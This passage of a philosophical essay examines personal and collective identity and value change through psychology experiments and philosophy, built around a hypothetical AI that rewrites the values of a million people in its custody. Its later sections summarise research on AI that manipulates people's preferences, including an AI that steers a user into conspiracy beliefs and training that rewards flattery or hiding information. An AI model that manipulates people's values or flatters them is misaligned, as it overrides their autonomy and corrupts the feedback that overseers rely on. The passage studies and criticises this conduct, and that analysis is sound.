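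Tobia leaves open what this says about identity itself. If the direction of a change doesn't affect whether someone survives it, then people's reactions to such stories are poor evidence about survival, because something irrelevant sways them. If it does, then whether someone is the same person depends partly on what is good. The same two possibilities apply to whether humanity survives a change in its values.

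### Bellshore

De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues (2015), in *Normative judgments and individual essence*, looked for the effect in things other than people. Some participants read about an invented country, Bellshore. At first, the local government in most regions teaches people to express their opinions freely in public, while in the others it teaches them to discriminate against one another for being different. Over the years, some regions change their policies until most regions teach discrimination. Other participants read the reverse, in which most regions come to teach free expression. Other stories were about a band whose songs become superficial, a university that stops letting students speak in lectures, a medical conference that turns commercial, and a physics paper whose author edits in unsupported claims. Each of these also had a version in which things improve.

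Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the country, band or other thing was "not really the same" as before. They also sided with either Person A, who thinks it is still the same, or Person B, who thinks the original no longer exists. The researchers averaged the two answers. Across all five stories, the mean score among 234 people was 5.67 for changes for the worse and 4.99 for changes for the better. The difference was in the same direction in each story.

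Both figures are above 4, the midpoint of the scale, whereas both of Tobia's averages for Phineas were below it. Participants leaned towards saying that the original was gone even when it had improved, and whether the change was for better or worse shifted their answers by only about two thirds of a point. People might therefore say that humanity was no longer the same if an AI had made everyone kinder, though less firmly than if it had made them crueller.

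The wording may explain part of the contrast with Phineas. Tobia asked people whether they agreed with a man who thinks that one person has died and another has taken his place, which is a strong claim. *The good ship Theseus* (De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) gives a fuller version of the question about Bellshore. Person A and Person B agree that the country is superficially much as it was, for example in its number of regions and people, and disagree only when they consider "what it really means to be Bellshore". This invites participants to look past everything that has stayed the same, much as Knobe did when he asked whether Phineas was "truly" Phineas. Someone could give a high rating and think that Bellshore still exists but has betrayed what it stood for.

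Bellshore's story is the closest of the five to that of the million survivors, because Bellshore changes only what its governments teach, while the band loses members and the university loses departments. But the change takes years, and some regions keep teaching the old values, so citizens can compare the two and turn back. In the moral version of the survivors' story, by contrast, nobody is left who objects to a beating.

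The experiment also makes it harder to explain such judgements entirely by our need to know whom to trust, since people don't have to cooperate with a physics paper. De Freitas and colleagues asked another 64 people how much each of the five things resembled a person, and the effect was no stronger for the things rated more person-like. The researchers suggest that people tend to include what they value in their idea of what a thing is. The need to know whom to trust might still explain why morality in particular matters so much when the thing is a person.

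### Liberals, conservatives and scouts

People disagree about which changes are for the worse. De Freitas and colleagues used this disagreement in a second experiment, with 244 people who placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. In one story, a scouting club includes compulsory lessons about being a good Christian on some of its trips, and later on almost all of them or, in another version, almost none. In the other, a conference on science and government comes to deal almost entirely with either climate change or military technology, depending on the version.

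The more conservative participants were, the more they thought that a group lost its identity by moving in a liberal direction, while liberals saw the greater loss when it moved in a conservative direction. Everyone who judged a particular change had read the same words, so the difference must come from the readers. The difference was modest, with political views accounting for only about 6 per cent of the variation in answers to each kind of change. But American liberals and conservatives who disagree about scout trips have far more in common with each other than either has with people who are indifferent to beatings.

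Politics has had a larger influence in research on the true self. In 2014, Newman, Bloom and Knobe reported that people are more likely to think a change reveals who someone is deep down if they approve of it. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the 2014 experiments with 803 Americans. In one, participants read about people who had changed for better or worse, for instance in how they treated ethnic minorities. On average, participants credited 2.7 out of four good changes to the person's true self, compared with 2.1 out of four bad changes and 1.5 out of four neutral ones, such as a switch between preferring cats and dogs. The pattern didn't hold for every story. Whether someone began to treat a romantic partner better or worse made no reliable difference.

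In the other experiment, some changes fit liberal values, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality, and others fit conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how much the person's true self had emerged.

| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
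| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Conservatives still gave the liberal changes a fairly high rating, perhaps because one of them was from greed to generosity, which few people of any party would object to. The general preference for good changes was weaker than in the 2014 results, and the influence of politics was much stronger.

Participants were also slightly more likely to think a change reflected the true self if they thought it fitted social norms. In the moral version of the million, people's own values and the norms around them both favour the timetable, so the survivors might well say that the AI had brought out what people were really like all along.

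### The essence of an institute

De Freitas and colleagues think that these judgements depend on what people take to be a thing's essence, or what lies at the core of that particular country or band. In a third experiment they asked 216 people whether the changed thing still reflected the "true essence" of the original. Agreement that it no longer did averaged 5.36 when the thing had got worse and 3.73 when it had got better, and these answers statistically explained the effect of direction on judgements of identity. Hardly anyone doubted that the thing was still a country, a band or whatever it had been before. People can doubt that Bellshore is still Bellshore while being sure that it is a country, and they can likewise doubt that the million carry on humanity without doubting that each of them is human.

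The researchers then changed what people believed about the essence. They told 640 people about the fictional Iserlohn Institute, which taught both academic subjects and Nazi ideology under the Nazi regime. Half learned that its real essence was academic and that the Nazi courses were "just a thin veneer". The other half learned the reverse. In the story, a new rector then abolished one kind of course.

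When the institute's essence was academic, agreement that the old institute was gone averaged 6.00 if only the Nazi courses remained and 4.45 if only the academic ones did. When its essence was Nazi, the averages were 4.04 if only the Nazi courses remained and 5.46 if only the academic ones did. Participants thought a Nazi institute lost more of its identity by dropping its Nazi courses than by dropping its academic ones, so they were not simply using the question to express disapproval.

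People thus seem to use their own values as a default, which they can give up if they learn that something is bad at its core. Someone convinced that humanity is cruel at heart might think that a population indifferent to beatings had only stopped pretending. But few people seem to think this badly even of individuals. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, found that Americans with a low opinion of others were more likely to expect a reformed character to relapse, but still tended to believe that people are good deep down. The belief was about as strong in Russia, Singapore and Colombia as in the United States.

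### What is humanity for?

Whether a change is good or bad may matter less than it appears to. De Freitas and colleagues speculated that their effect arises only for things that people think have a purpose. Perhaps people believe that bands exist to make meaningful music and that human beings exist to be morally good. Rose, Schaffer and Tobia, in *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, turned this into a rival explanation, in which people decide whether something has survived by asking whether it still serves its purpose. On this account, improvement and decline matter only because people assume that the purpose is good, so an improvement helps the thing keep serving it.

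To separate the two explanations, Rose and colleagues added new endings to the story of the Iserlohn Institute. In one, the rector closes every course and turns the institute into an organisation that helps Jews and hinders the genocide. In another, he turns it into a centre for research on chemical weapons. The first change is a great moral improvement, but in both cases the institute stops teaching. On a scale where higher numbers meant that the old institute still existed, 293 people gave an average of 4.24 if it went on teaching and 2.75 if it stopped. The averages were closer for changes for the better (3.83) and for the worse (3.15). For a band, too, keeping its purpose mattered more than whether the change was for the better or worse. For a physics paper and a hedge trimmer, whether the change was for the better or worse made no reliable difference.

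In a second set of experiments on the same four things, the researchers used a computer search to find the causal model that best fitted people's answers. In each model, people's views on whether something had kept its purpose directly affected their views on whether it had survived, while their moral opinions of it had at most an indirect effect.

This is good evidence that purpose matters, but it doesn't show that values have no influence of their own. The endings that destroy the purpose are also the most drastic, so the size of the change could explain part of the result. For example, an institute that stops teaching has changed more than one that drops some of its courses. The causal models also have the same weakness as those in the dementia study, since each participant gave all the answers in a single sitting.

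Rose and colleagues did not test whether their account extends to persons or to humanity. People set up universities to teach, but nobody set up humanity, so people can disagree about what it is for. A believer may think that God made human beings to love one another, and an atheist may think that they are not for anything. If people judge humanity's survival by its purpose, these two could hate cruelty equally and still disagree about whether the moral version is still humanity. Rose and Schaffer had earlier found that people tend to regard parts as a single whole when the parts serve a purpose together. The atheist may therefore see only a large number of human beings, and doubt that there is a humanity to survive.

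The AI could also give the million a purpose. If they came to believe that humans exist to keep the timetable, they would think humanity was serving its purpose better than ever.

Two of the three researchers think philosophers should ignore these judgements, because to the extent that people see purposes everywhere, they are reasoning from "benighted superstition". An earlier experiment by Rose, about a rock that supplied minerals to micro-organisms, helps to explain their view. People judged whether the rock had survived by whether it could still supply the minerals, and grinding it to powder made no more difference than denting it. If ordinary judgement goes this far wrong about rocks, it may be no guide to when objects really persist. Humanity's case is different if the question is what people have in mind when they want it to survive, because that may include a purpose even if they are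 wrong to think humanity has one.

### Shared values and a shared past

The participants in these experiments judged institutions they did not belong to. The psychologist Fabio Sani has studied how members see the persistence of their own group. *Perceived collective continuity* (Sani, Bowe and colleagues, 2007) introduced a questionnaire that measures two parts of this perception. Cultural continuity is the sense that a group passes its values, beliefs and traditions from one generation to the next. Historical continuity is the sense that the events and periods in its past are causally connected and form a coherent story.

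An AI that rewrites people's values damages cultural continuity but may leave historical continuity intact. People in the moral version have abandoned much of what their grandparents taught them, but they still have their records and can tell a connected story from the first stone tools to the timetable. The AI's takeover would be an episode in that story, as a conquest or a forced conversion is in the history of many nations.

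People may not always separate a group's history from its culture. *An Exploration of the Perceived Collective Continuity Scale*, a French test of the questionnaire, found that answers about France separated into history and culture, but answers about the people of the Camargue, a region in the south, did not. It is hard to predict whether answers about humanity would separate, since humanity has a long common past but no single set of traditions to hand down.

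A sense of continuity can also meet an emotional need. In one experiment reported in Sani's *Perceiving collective continuity* (2008), 88 students in Valencia wrote about either their own death or their next important exam. Those who wrote about death then saw more continuity in the Spanish nation and identified with it more strongly. Sani's explanation is that belonging to something that lasts gives people a kind of symbolic immortality. If so, frightened people in AI custody might insist that humanity continues, no matter what the AI has done, while survivors whom the AI had made perfectly content would have less need to believe it.

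Members of a group can disagree so deeply about what it essentially is that they split. In *Contested identities and schisms in groups*, Sani and Reicher (2000) analysed a video and a booklet from Forward in Faith, an organisation that opposed ordaining women as priests in the Church of England. Its members believed this would change the essence of the Church and threaten its existence. Anglicans who welcomed women priests presumably thought the Church was correcting a mistake. In *When consensus fails*, Sani and Reicher (1998) had described a similar split in the Italian Communist Party, whose factions could not reconcile their ideas of what the party was.

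Whether the Anglican opponents fought on inside the Church or left it depended on whether they expected a hearing. *Should we stay or should we go?*, a later study of 211 Church officials who opposed women's ordination, found that those who believed the Church had lost its identity were more inclined to leave, partly because they felt unable to voice their dissent. The million whose values the AI has left alone are worse off than these officials. They may believe the AI has destroyed what humanity was, but they can't overrule it and have nowhere else to go. The rewritten million won't split over the question, because the AI has changed them all.

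### Jim the killer and Xanthon the alien

None of these experiments asked about humanity itself, but Phillips's *'They're Not True Humans'* comes closer by asking who counts as human. Some of the 413 participants read about another Jim, a psychopathic serial killer who sees nothing wrong with torture. Others read about Xanthon, a kind and principled alien who once donated an organ to save a life. They rated how natural certain statements sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. The statement that Jim is biologically human but in a deeper sense "not a true human after all" averaged 4.41. The statement that Xanthon is not biologically human but is a true human in the deeper sense averaged 4.71.

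Phillips concludes that people use "human" both for members of the species and for anyone with a deep commitment to doing what is right. By the second standard, a population without moral concern might not be truly human. But both averages are only a little above the midpoint. Jim is also committed to making others suffer, whereas the people in the moral version just don't mind if others suffer. And the experiment concerned individuals. Nobody thinks that humanity ends because it includes some people like Jim, as it always has.

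Phillips was trying to explain how people can dehumanise others they know to be human. In 1993, a mob in the Romanian village of Hadareni killed three Roma and burned thirteen houses. One member of the mob told an interviewer that this was not murder, because Gypsies "are not really people". She justified this by calling the Roma criminals. Like the racist in Knobe's example, she knew the people she degraded were human, and she used a moral complaint as her excuse.

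### Asking the survivors

Suppose we asked the Bellshore question about humanity instead of the country, both to people today and to the million survivors in the moral version. People today would see a moral collapse, and most would say that the original humanity is gone. The survivors would see an improvement, as if the population had finally learned to be punctual. Tobia similarly mentions that Charlie Gordon, after his operation, might judge his own identity differently than an observer would.

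The survivors might be less confident than this suggests. Participants who read about an improvement still leaned towards saying the original was gone, and those who read that the Iserlohn Institute had become a purer version of what it essentially was gave answers close to the midpoint. If the survivors reason the same way, they may be unsure whether humanity is still the same, though they like what it has become. To make them certain, the AI might also have to change their beliefs about what humanity used to be like.

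We would have less to disagree about with people in the other two versions. People who want only quiet days still think cruelty is wrong, so they share most of the values we would judge them by. People in the feeling version might even agree with us that a humanity without love has lost something essential, though the thought would not upset them.

In the moral version, neither we nor the survivors are neutral judges. The tendency that leads us to see a break in humanity's continuity when compassion disappears would lead the survivors to see one if compassion returned. If a rescuer restored everyone's horror of beatings, people who had cared only about the timetable might expect humanity as they knew it to end. The AI can't settle the matter either, because it has its own preferences about what people should be like.

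This doesn't make the two answers equally good. A judgement that depends on values can still be correct if those values are correct, and we have good reason to think that a beating is worse than a late dinner. But someone who argues this way is defending compassion, and could defend it just as well while accepting that humanity survived without it.

The two sides could still agree on many facts, such as how many people there are, what species they belong to and whether their historical records are unbroken. Defining humanity by such facts would make the answer depend less on who is asked. But people who want humanity to survive for the sake of its compassion would have no reason to accept that definition.

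## The Russian nobleman and the vampire

People sometimes foresee a change in their own values and try to guard against it. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist, and to regard her husband as only his later self.

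His ideals do fade. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document, and he says that he releases her from her promise.

Normally his request would release her, because the person who received a promise can waive it. The exception is when that person's judgement is clouded. If a friend who is giving up smoking makes you promise never to hand over a cigarette, you needn't give in when the friend begs for one. But the husband's judgement isn't clouded; he has changed his mind about land. If his wife still feels bound, Parfit argues, she must think that the man asking is in some sense not the man she promised, and that doing as he asks would betray the young man she married.

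The *psychological connectedness* between the two men has weakened. Parfit uses this term for direct links such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. These links vary in number and strength. Parfit thinks that when they are weak enough, it can be more accurate to describe one life as a series of selves, much as historians divide English history into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and later periods.

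The Norman Conquest weakened the continuity of England's people and political system, and it may be unclear whether the same nation survived. Once we know how much each kind of continuity weakened, Parfit says, "There is nothing left to know." If humanity is like a nation in this respect, then once we know that the million kept their memories, records and powers of reasoning but lost their moral concern, we know all the facts about humanity's survival. We could still disagree about how to describe what happened and how much it matters.

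### Binding a later self

Suppose the AI had announced its plan a week in advance, and a man in the moral version had asked his sister, whom the AI was going to leave unaltered, for a promise like the Russian's. She promised not to believe him if he ever said he was content, and to have him changed back if she could. After the AI alters him, he cares only about the timetable and tells her to forget the promise. By Parfit's reasoning, she may still be bound by it, because the brother she promised is no longer there to release her.

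Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, finds a flaw in this reasoning. Parfit also holds that people can bind only their present selves by a promise. But the young Russian is trying to give away land that only his later self will inherit. If the later self is too different to release the wife from her promise, he is also too different for the young man to have had any right to give away the later self's inheritance. Beck adds that the husband has kept many of his memories, projects and traits, so he should keep some of his right to release her. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, and may no longer be the self who promised. She may not even be his wife, since marriage vows end when a spouse dies and Parfit compares the change in the husband to a death.

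The sister faces the same difficulty. The more thoroughly the AI has replaced her brother, the weaker the old brother's claim to decide what happens to the new one. If he is still largely the same man, his present wishes count for more. People who say that the rewriting ended humanity therefore weaken one argument for reversing it, because their view implies that the survivors are a new people whom the old humanity had no right to bind. The sister may have another reason to act, because her brother's indifference leaves other people exposed to beatings, and they have a claim to her help whatever she promised him.

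### An offer from the vampires

The Russian knows what he may become and dislikes it. Other changes are harder to judge in advance. In *The Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul imagines a single chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. You would gain immortality, speed, strength and new senses, and be undead. When you ask for advice, you learn that all your friends and relatives have already become vampires. They tell you, "It is the best thing ever."

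Becoming a vampire would be what Paul calls a transformative experience, which has two parts. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes her definitions. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without having that kind of experience. It is *personally* transformative if it changes your point of view enough to substantially revise your core preferences, or to revise how you experience being yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an ordinary example of both. It teaches people what love is like and tends to change whom and what they care about.

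Each part prevents your present values from settling the choice. People usually choose by asking how good each option would be for them, but you can't say how good a vampire's life would be if you have no idea what it is like to live one. Even if someone described that life to you perfectly, you would still have to decide whose tastes should count, because you may find the thought of drinking blood revolting now, but as a vampire you would look forward to it. If you used your human tastes, you would ignore those of the person who has to live with the decision, but if you used the vampire's, you would hand the choice to someone who doesn't exist yet and whom you may not wish to become.

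According to Bykvist's (2015) review of *Transformative Experience*, Paul thinks one way to choose rationally is to value discovering what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out to be good. It could then be rational to become a vampire if you are curious enough, or to stay human if you don't care about discovery.

The vampire case resembles the desire and feeling versions more than the moral version. A person who has always been ambitious may not know what it would be like to want only quiet days, and it might be better than they expect. But the main objection to becoming indifferent to cruelty is what it would mean for the person being beaten, and you can know that without knowing how the indifference feels. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew draws a similar line about parenthood in *Nudging for changing selves* (2022). He considers only whether having a child would be good for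 the parent, and sets aside whether it would be good for the child or morally good.

### Why later approval is weak evidence

The vampires are enthusiastic about being vampires, and you have a reason to listen to them because they know what it is like and you don't. But becoming vampires also gave them new tastes, which bias their judgment, and they can't assess their new life by their old preferences.

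Evidence supports a claim only if we would be less likely to see it were the claim false. If becoming a vampire makes people love being vampires, they will praise it whether or not it is a good life by any other standard. This applies even more to the desire version, where the AI has chosen people's wishes to fit the life it gives them. If 99 out of 100 survivors would approve of their life whether it was good or bad, their approval is no evidence of which it is. Complaints would be much stronger evidence, because if people whom an AI had designed to be content were still miserable, something would have to be badly wrong.

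Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines decisions people make because they expect to be glad of them later. We often reason this way without trouble, as when we work on a paper instead of going to the cinema because tomorrow we'll be glad we did. In other cases the reasoning plainly fails. A drug might lead you to make choices that seriously harmed you, while warping your perceptions so that you were happy with those choices and glad you had taken it. Expecting to be glad would not be a good reason to take that drug.

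In that example the later gladness is unreasonable. Harman is more interested in cases where it is reasonable and still doesn't justify the choice. A fourteen-year-old wonders whether to have a child now. If she does, she will love the child and reasonably be glad that it exists. Yet she should wait until she is older. Her later gladness would come from her love for a particular child, and she doesn't have that love when she is deciding.

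The mistake comes from applying a plausible principle about beliefs to desires. If you know that a better-informed future self will believe something, you arguably should believe it now, because the truth won't have changed in the meantime. But what it is reasonable to want does change, Harman argues, because we come to love different people and acquire different characters. She gives the example of someone who likes being lazy and challenging authority, and who knows that joining the Army Reserves would make them tougher and more respectful, and proud of it. She denies that this future pride is a good reason to join.

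Some of the survivors can therefore reasonably be glad of the rewriting, but it doesn't follow that the AI did them a favour. In the desire version, a man may have found close friends among the people who share his small tasks, and he may not want a life in which he never met them. But he had no such friends before the rewriting, and their later importance to him gave the AI no reason to go ahead. The moral version is more like the drug, because people who don't mind beatings are in no position to judge whether it is good not to mind them.

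### Better off, as judged by themselves

Policymakers face a mild version of the same problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments "nudge" people, which means changing how options are presented without removing any, for instance by putting healthy dishes at the top of a menu. A nudge is supposed to leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, concedes that this standard is ambiguous. It works well when people have clear preferences beforehand or are struggling with self-control, but less well when they would be content with the results of several different nudges, or when a nudge shapes the preferences by which they later judge it.

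The standard has most trouble with transformative experiences. Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the standard gives no unique answer in these cases, since people might be happy with their choices either way. They think asking directly about welfare might settle some of them, though it is doubtful whether the two lives can be measured on a common scale.

Pettigrew gives an example in which the standard seems to approve of something wrong. A man prefers to remain childless, and the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child, his preferences reverse, and he is grateful for the nudge. Thaler and Sunstein's test idealises him by giving him unlimited time and evidence and removing his errors of reasoning, but he would still judge by a father's values. The million's approval would pass the test in the same way, since they reason as well as ever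 and the AI could safely tell them everything it had done.

An obvious fix is to ask people both before and after a change whether they approve of it. Pettigrew thinks even two approvals are not enough to make a nudge legitimate. But one refusal may be enough to rule a change out, and the million would have refused all three rewritings.

### Working towards a value

If people must always judge a change by their old values, they can never have good reason to acquire new ones. The philosopher Agnes Callard resists this conclusion in *Aspiration* (2018). She argues that much important change comes through gradual work rather than a single leap into the unknown. A student who takes a music appreciation class may not yet love the music, and can't fully say what is good about it, but suspects that it has something to value and tries to learn to hear it. Callard calls this effort *aspiration*. An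 aspirant acts on a partial grasp of a value to grasp it better.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a character, Giang, who could become an aspirant. He values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. He thinks his friend Gail gets the balance right, and he is sure that spending time with her would gradually make him more like her. Giang doesn't yet share the values he is moving towards, but he has some idea of what they are. He can also stop seeing Gail if he dislikes how he is changing.

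An AI that rewrites people overnight gives them no such chances. They wake up caring about the timetable, without having first suspected that it mattered, tried living by it, and found it worth their attention. A new parent's love is at least a response to the child, whom the parent can get to know, but the survivors' devotion isn't a response to anything they have discovered about timetables.

Changes that people didn't choose can still teach them something. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, point out that because human beings are vulnerable, dependent and liable to affliction, they are exposed to transformations they never sought, both good and bad. Many of these unfold gradually. A person who falls seriously ill did not aspire to change, but may come to value small pleasures after learning how quickly they can disappear.

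An AI could imitate this by arranging people's circumstances so that experience changes their values. Pettigrew cites research on "socialised values", which found that police training leads recruits to value conformity more. If the AI gave the million only quiet days and small tasks, many might grow into the desire version within ten years and learn something about contentment. But they would learn only what the AI had chosen to teach them, and it would remain an open question whether values that a manipulator has arranged can be a person's own.

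### How much weight for the old values?

Pettigrew wrote his book after years of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He proposes that a person facing such a choice should act like the head of a company whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. Each self scores the possible outcomes by its own values. The person gives each self a weight, takes the weighted average of their scores, and chooses the option with the higher result.

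Suppose someone can choose between the desire version and an unaltered life in the same custody, and each future has a score out of 100 under each of the two sets of values.

| | Rewritten future | Unaltered future |
|---|---|---|
| Old values | 20 | 70 |
| New values | 90 | 30 |

Each set of values prefers the future in which people have those values. Let *w* be the weight of the old values, so that the new ones get 1 − *w*. A simple average then gives:

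- Rewritten future: 20*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90 − 70*w*
- Unaltered future: 70*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 + 40*w*

With the scores fixed, the result depends only on *w*, the weight given to the old values. The unaltered future wins when 30 + 40*w* is greater than 90 − 70*w*, or when *w* is above 60/110 (about 0.55). If both sets of values count equally, the rewritten future wins by 55 to 50. If the old values get a weight of 0.6, the unaltered future wins by 54 to 48.

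Pettigrew's own rule is the same as this simple average, except that it counts only the values that people hold at some time in the future being evaluated. In the unaltered future nobody ever acquires the new values, so their score of 30 drops out and that future is worth 70 whatever *w* is. It wins when 70 is greater than 90 − 70*w*, which means when *w* is above about 0.29. With equal weights, the unaltered future now wins by 70 to 55, reversing the earlier result.

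He defends the rule with a story about two set menus, each of which begins with a pill. The first pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. The second makes you hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. Either pill makes you prefer the ice cream, which only the second menu includes. Yet the first menu is obviously better, because you will love what you eat. On this view, how much people value the life they have matters, not how they rank it against a life they don't have.

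The rule gives survivors no protection if the AI can raise the scores at will. Suppose it made people so enthusiastic that, under their new values, they scored the rewritten future at 900 instead of 90. The old values would then need a weight above 0.94 to prevail. Perhaps 900 points on the new scale are worth no more than 90 on the old one. Pettigrew's method requires that different selves' scores can be compared, and he spends a chapter on whether they can.

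The method also has a technical weakness, which he admits. Its verdict can depend on how much detail the outcomes are described in. In one of his examples, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 if the outcome is simply "becoming Sophie's parent", but 0 if the description also says whether she is an introvert or an extrovert. Remaining childless scores 1 either way, so the extra detail reverses the decision. His answer is to describe everything that any past, present or possible future self would care about, which in a proper comparison with the moral version would include how punctual the meals were.

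### Reasons for choosing a weight

The natural starting point is to give all selves equal weight, but Pettigrew thinks this makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Suppose you live in an oppressive society and can either make it somewhat less oppressive or train yourself to approve of it. With equal weights, you should train yourself if you would come to approve strongly enough, a conclusion he finds monstrous. We could avoid it by giving no weight to selves with impermissible values, which would presumably exclude anyone indifferent to beatings. That still leaves the milder cases we call selling out, in which someone drops a commitment because another would be easier to satisfy.

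He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are close to one's present values, comparing only the values that bear on the decision. In the desire version, people still agree with their former selves about cruelty, but they disagree on the values that matter when deciding how to spend a life. This weighting also addresses the problem of the AI that inflates its scores, because the more strongly the new values favour the rewritten future, the further they are from the old ones and the less weight they deserve.

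Other considerations favour the new values. People may give more weight to selves who share their memories and beliefs, and the million have kept their memories. Someone whose values change early in life also has many more years under the new values than under the old.

Past values can also have a claim on us, because our earlier selves made sacrifices that benefit us. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who longed for years to be a musician and gave up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago her passion switched to physics. Her studies have won her a university place, and he thinks she may reasonably give some weight to the dream she worked so hard for. A survivor in the desire version who spent a decade training as a surgeon owes something similar to her earlier self. If a rescuer offered to restore her ambition, she would have a reason to consider the offer even though she no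 longer felt that ambition.

Pettigrew thinks reason requires very little here. People can reflect on these considerations when they set their own weights, and two sensible people could choose different weights. That is tolerable when Giang decides whether to see more of Gail, but more troubling when an AI decides for a million people, because the AI could justify either future by picking a convenient value of *w*.

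### A machine that serves preferences

AI developers have to make this choice whether or not they notice it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe that existing techniques generally represent what people want with a single fixed reward function, a rule that scores how good each step is. But people's preferences change, and an AI can influence them. The researchers built a mathematical model in which each state of a person's mind has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. They then asked which strategy would be best for an AI with each of several goals.

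Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it showed him some anyway, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. An AI that scores each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time loses 100 points for the first, because he objects, and gains 100 for each later one, because he has started to enjoy them. After three exposures it is 100 points ahead, so if it plans that far, its best strategy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

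Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple model with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If satisfaction after the change is higher in the long run than it could ever be without it, an AI that serves whatever preferences people have at each moment, and plans far enough ahead, will always bring the change about. The figures for the million meet this condition. Rewritten people score their lives at 90 and unaltered people at 70, so such an AI would rewrite them.

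Serving people's *final* preferences is worse still, because their earlier objections don't count at all. The machine has an incentive to manipulate Bob even if it plans only one step ahead. The researchers think a common way of training language models resembles this goal. People rate a model's answers after reading them, so training may reward the model for winning them over by flattering them or hiding information.

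A machine that serves people's *initial* preferences gains nothing by making them easier to please. This approach would have protected the million, whose old values scored the rewritten future at only 20. But it also locks people into those preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and pull him back if he loses interest. The approach also doesn't always prevent the machine from changing people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI encourages him, he becomes one, and he finds that he hates it. The AI keeps pushing him to write because that is what he wanted at the start.

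The researchers compared eight goals in all. One is to judge the machine's actions by the preferences people would have developed without it. Another is to treat one set of preferences as correct, as in coherent extrapolated volition, but then someone has to decide what is correct. Every goal either allowed influence that people might not want or made the machine so cautious that it was often useless. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

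Their most cautious proposal lets a machine act only if every version of the person that could come about would be at least as well served as if the machine did nothing. Bob's AI would leave him alone, since his present self objects to the conspiracy theories. The rule would also have forbidden the rewriting of the million. But the rule depends on what "doing nothing" means, which is unclear for an AI that already feeds and houses everyone. It also favours whatever situation the machine finds when it starts. If an AI with this rule took custody of the million after the rewriting, it could not restore them. Restoration would score well by their old values but only 30 by their new ones, against 90 for doing nothing, and the rule blocks any action that leaves even one version of a person worse served.

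## Ann and Beth

Ann is a philosopher whose devotion to her work has grown over many years. Her colleague Beth produces less. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he has a team of brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. When Beth next thinks about what matters to her, she finds that her preferences all support a life of philosophy, and she embraces that life wholeheartedly. She now matches Ann in every relevant part of her psychology.

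Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, takes this case from a 1995 book by Alfred Mele, who thinks Beth only seems to govern herself. Ann acquired her values "under her own steam", whereas the dean and his helpers chose the direction of Beth's life. There is nothing wrong with loving philosophy, so if Beth's new values are defective, the defect must lie in how she got them. The same is true of the million people in the desire version, since there is nothing wrong with wanting quiet days.

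### Endorsement or history

Harry Frankfurt thought that Beth's history makes no difference. His theory starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. One drug addict wishes she didn't crave the drug, so the craving is in a sense foreign to her. Another is glad of his craving, which makes it his own even though he couldn't resist it if he tried. Frankfurt later required that a person be wholeheartedly behind a desire and that it fit reasonably well with the rest of their psychology. If someone meets these requirements, he wrote, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele's *Moral Responsibility*, 2025). Beth's love of philosophy meets them, so on Frankfurt's view it is her own.

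In an early discussion cited in Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011), Frankfurt distinguished a manipulator who keeps interfering with someone's mind from one who installs a stable character and then leaves it alone. He held that the victim can act freely only in the second case. By this standard, an AI that rewrote the million once could leave them with values of their own, but an AI that adjusted them whenever they wavered could not.

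Mele and John Christman defended a *historical condition*, on which people's values are their own only if they acquired them in the right way. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) describes both versions. For Mele, a value is not authentically someone's if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their ability to assess and revise their values, and as a result they cannot get rid of it. Christman's original test was whether the person approved of the process that produced the value, or would have approved, without being irrational or lacking self-awareness. Beth fails Mele's test, and presumably Christman's too.

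Christman later changed his test to one about the present. It is now whether Beth would feel alienated from her love of philosophy if she reflected on it at length, knowing where it came from. Weimer objects that her answer depends on her current psychology, which the brainwashers changed. The test could therefore give different results for different versions of the million. People in the moral version might learn what the AI did to their consciences and not mind. People in the desire version still think it wrong to alter someone's mind by force, so some might come to feel that their taste for quiet days is not really theirs.

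A good history may not be enough either. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who carefully decides to make herself dependent on heroin so she can study the experience. Later she judges the experiment too dangerous and wants to stop, but she can't control the craving she chose. A woman who asked an AI to remove her ambition might end up in a similar position if she later wanted it back and the AI refused.

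### Waking up with a killer's values

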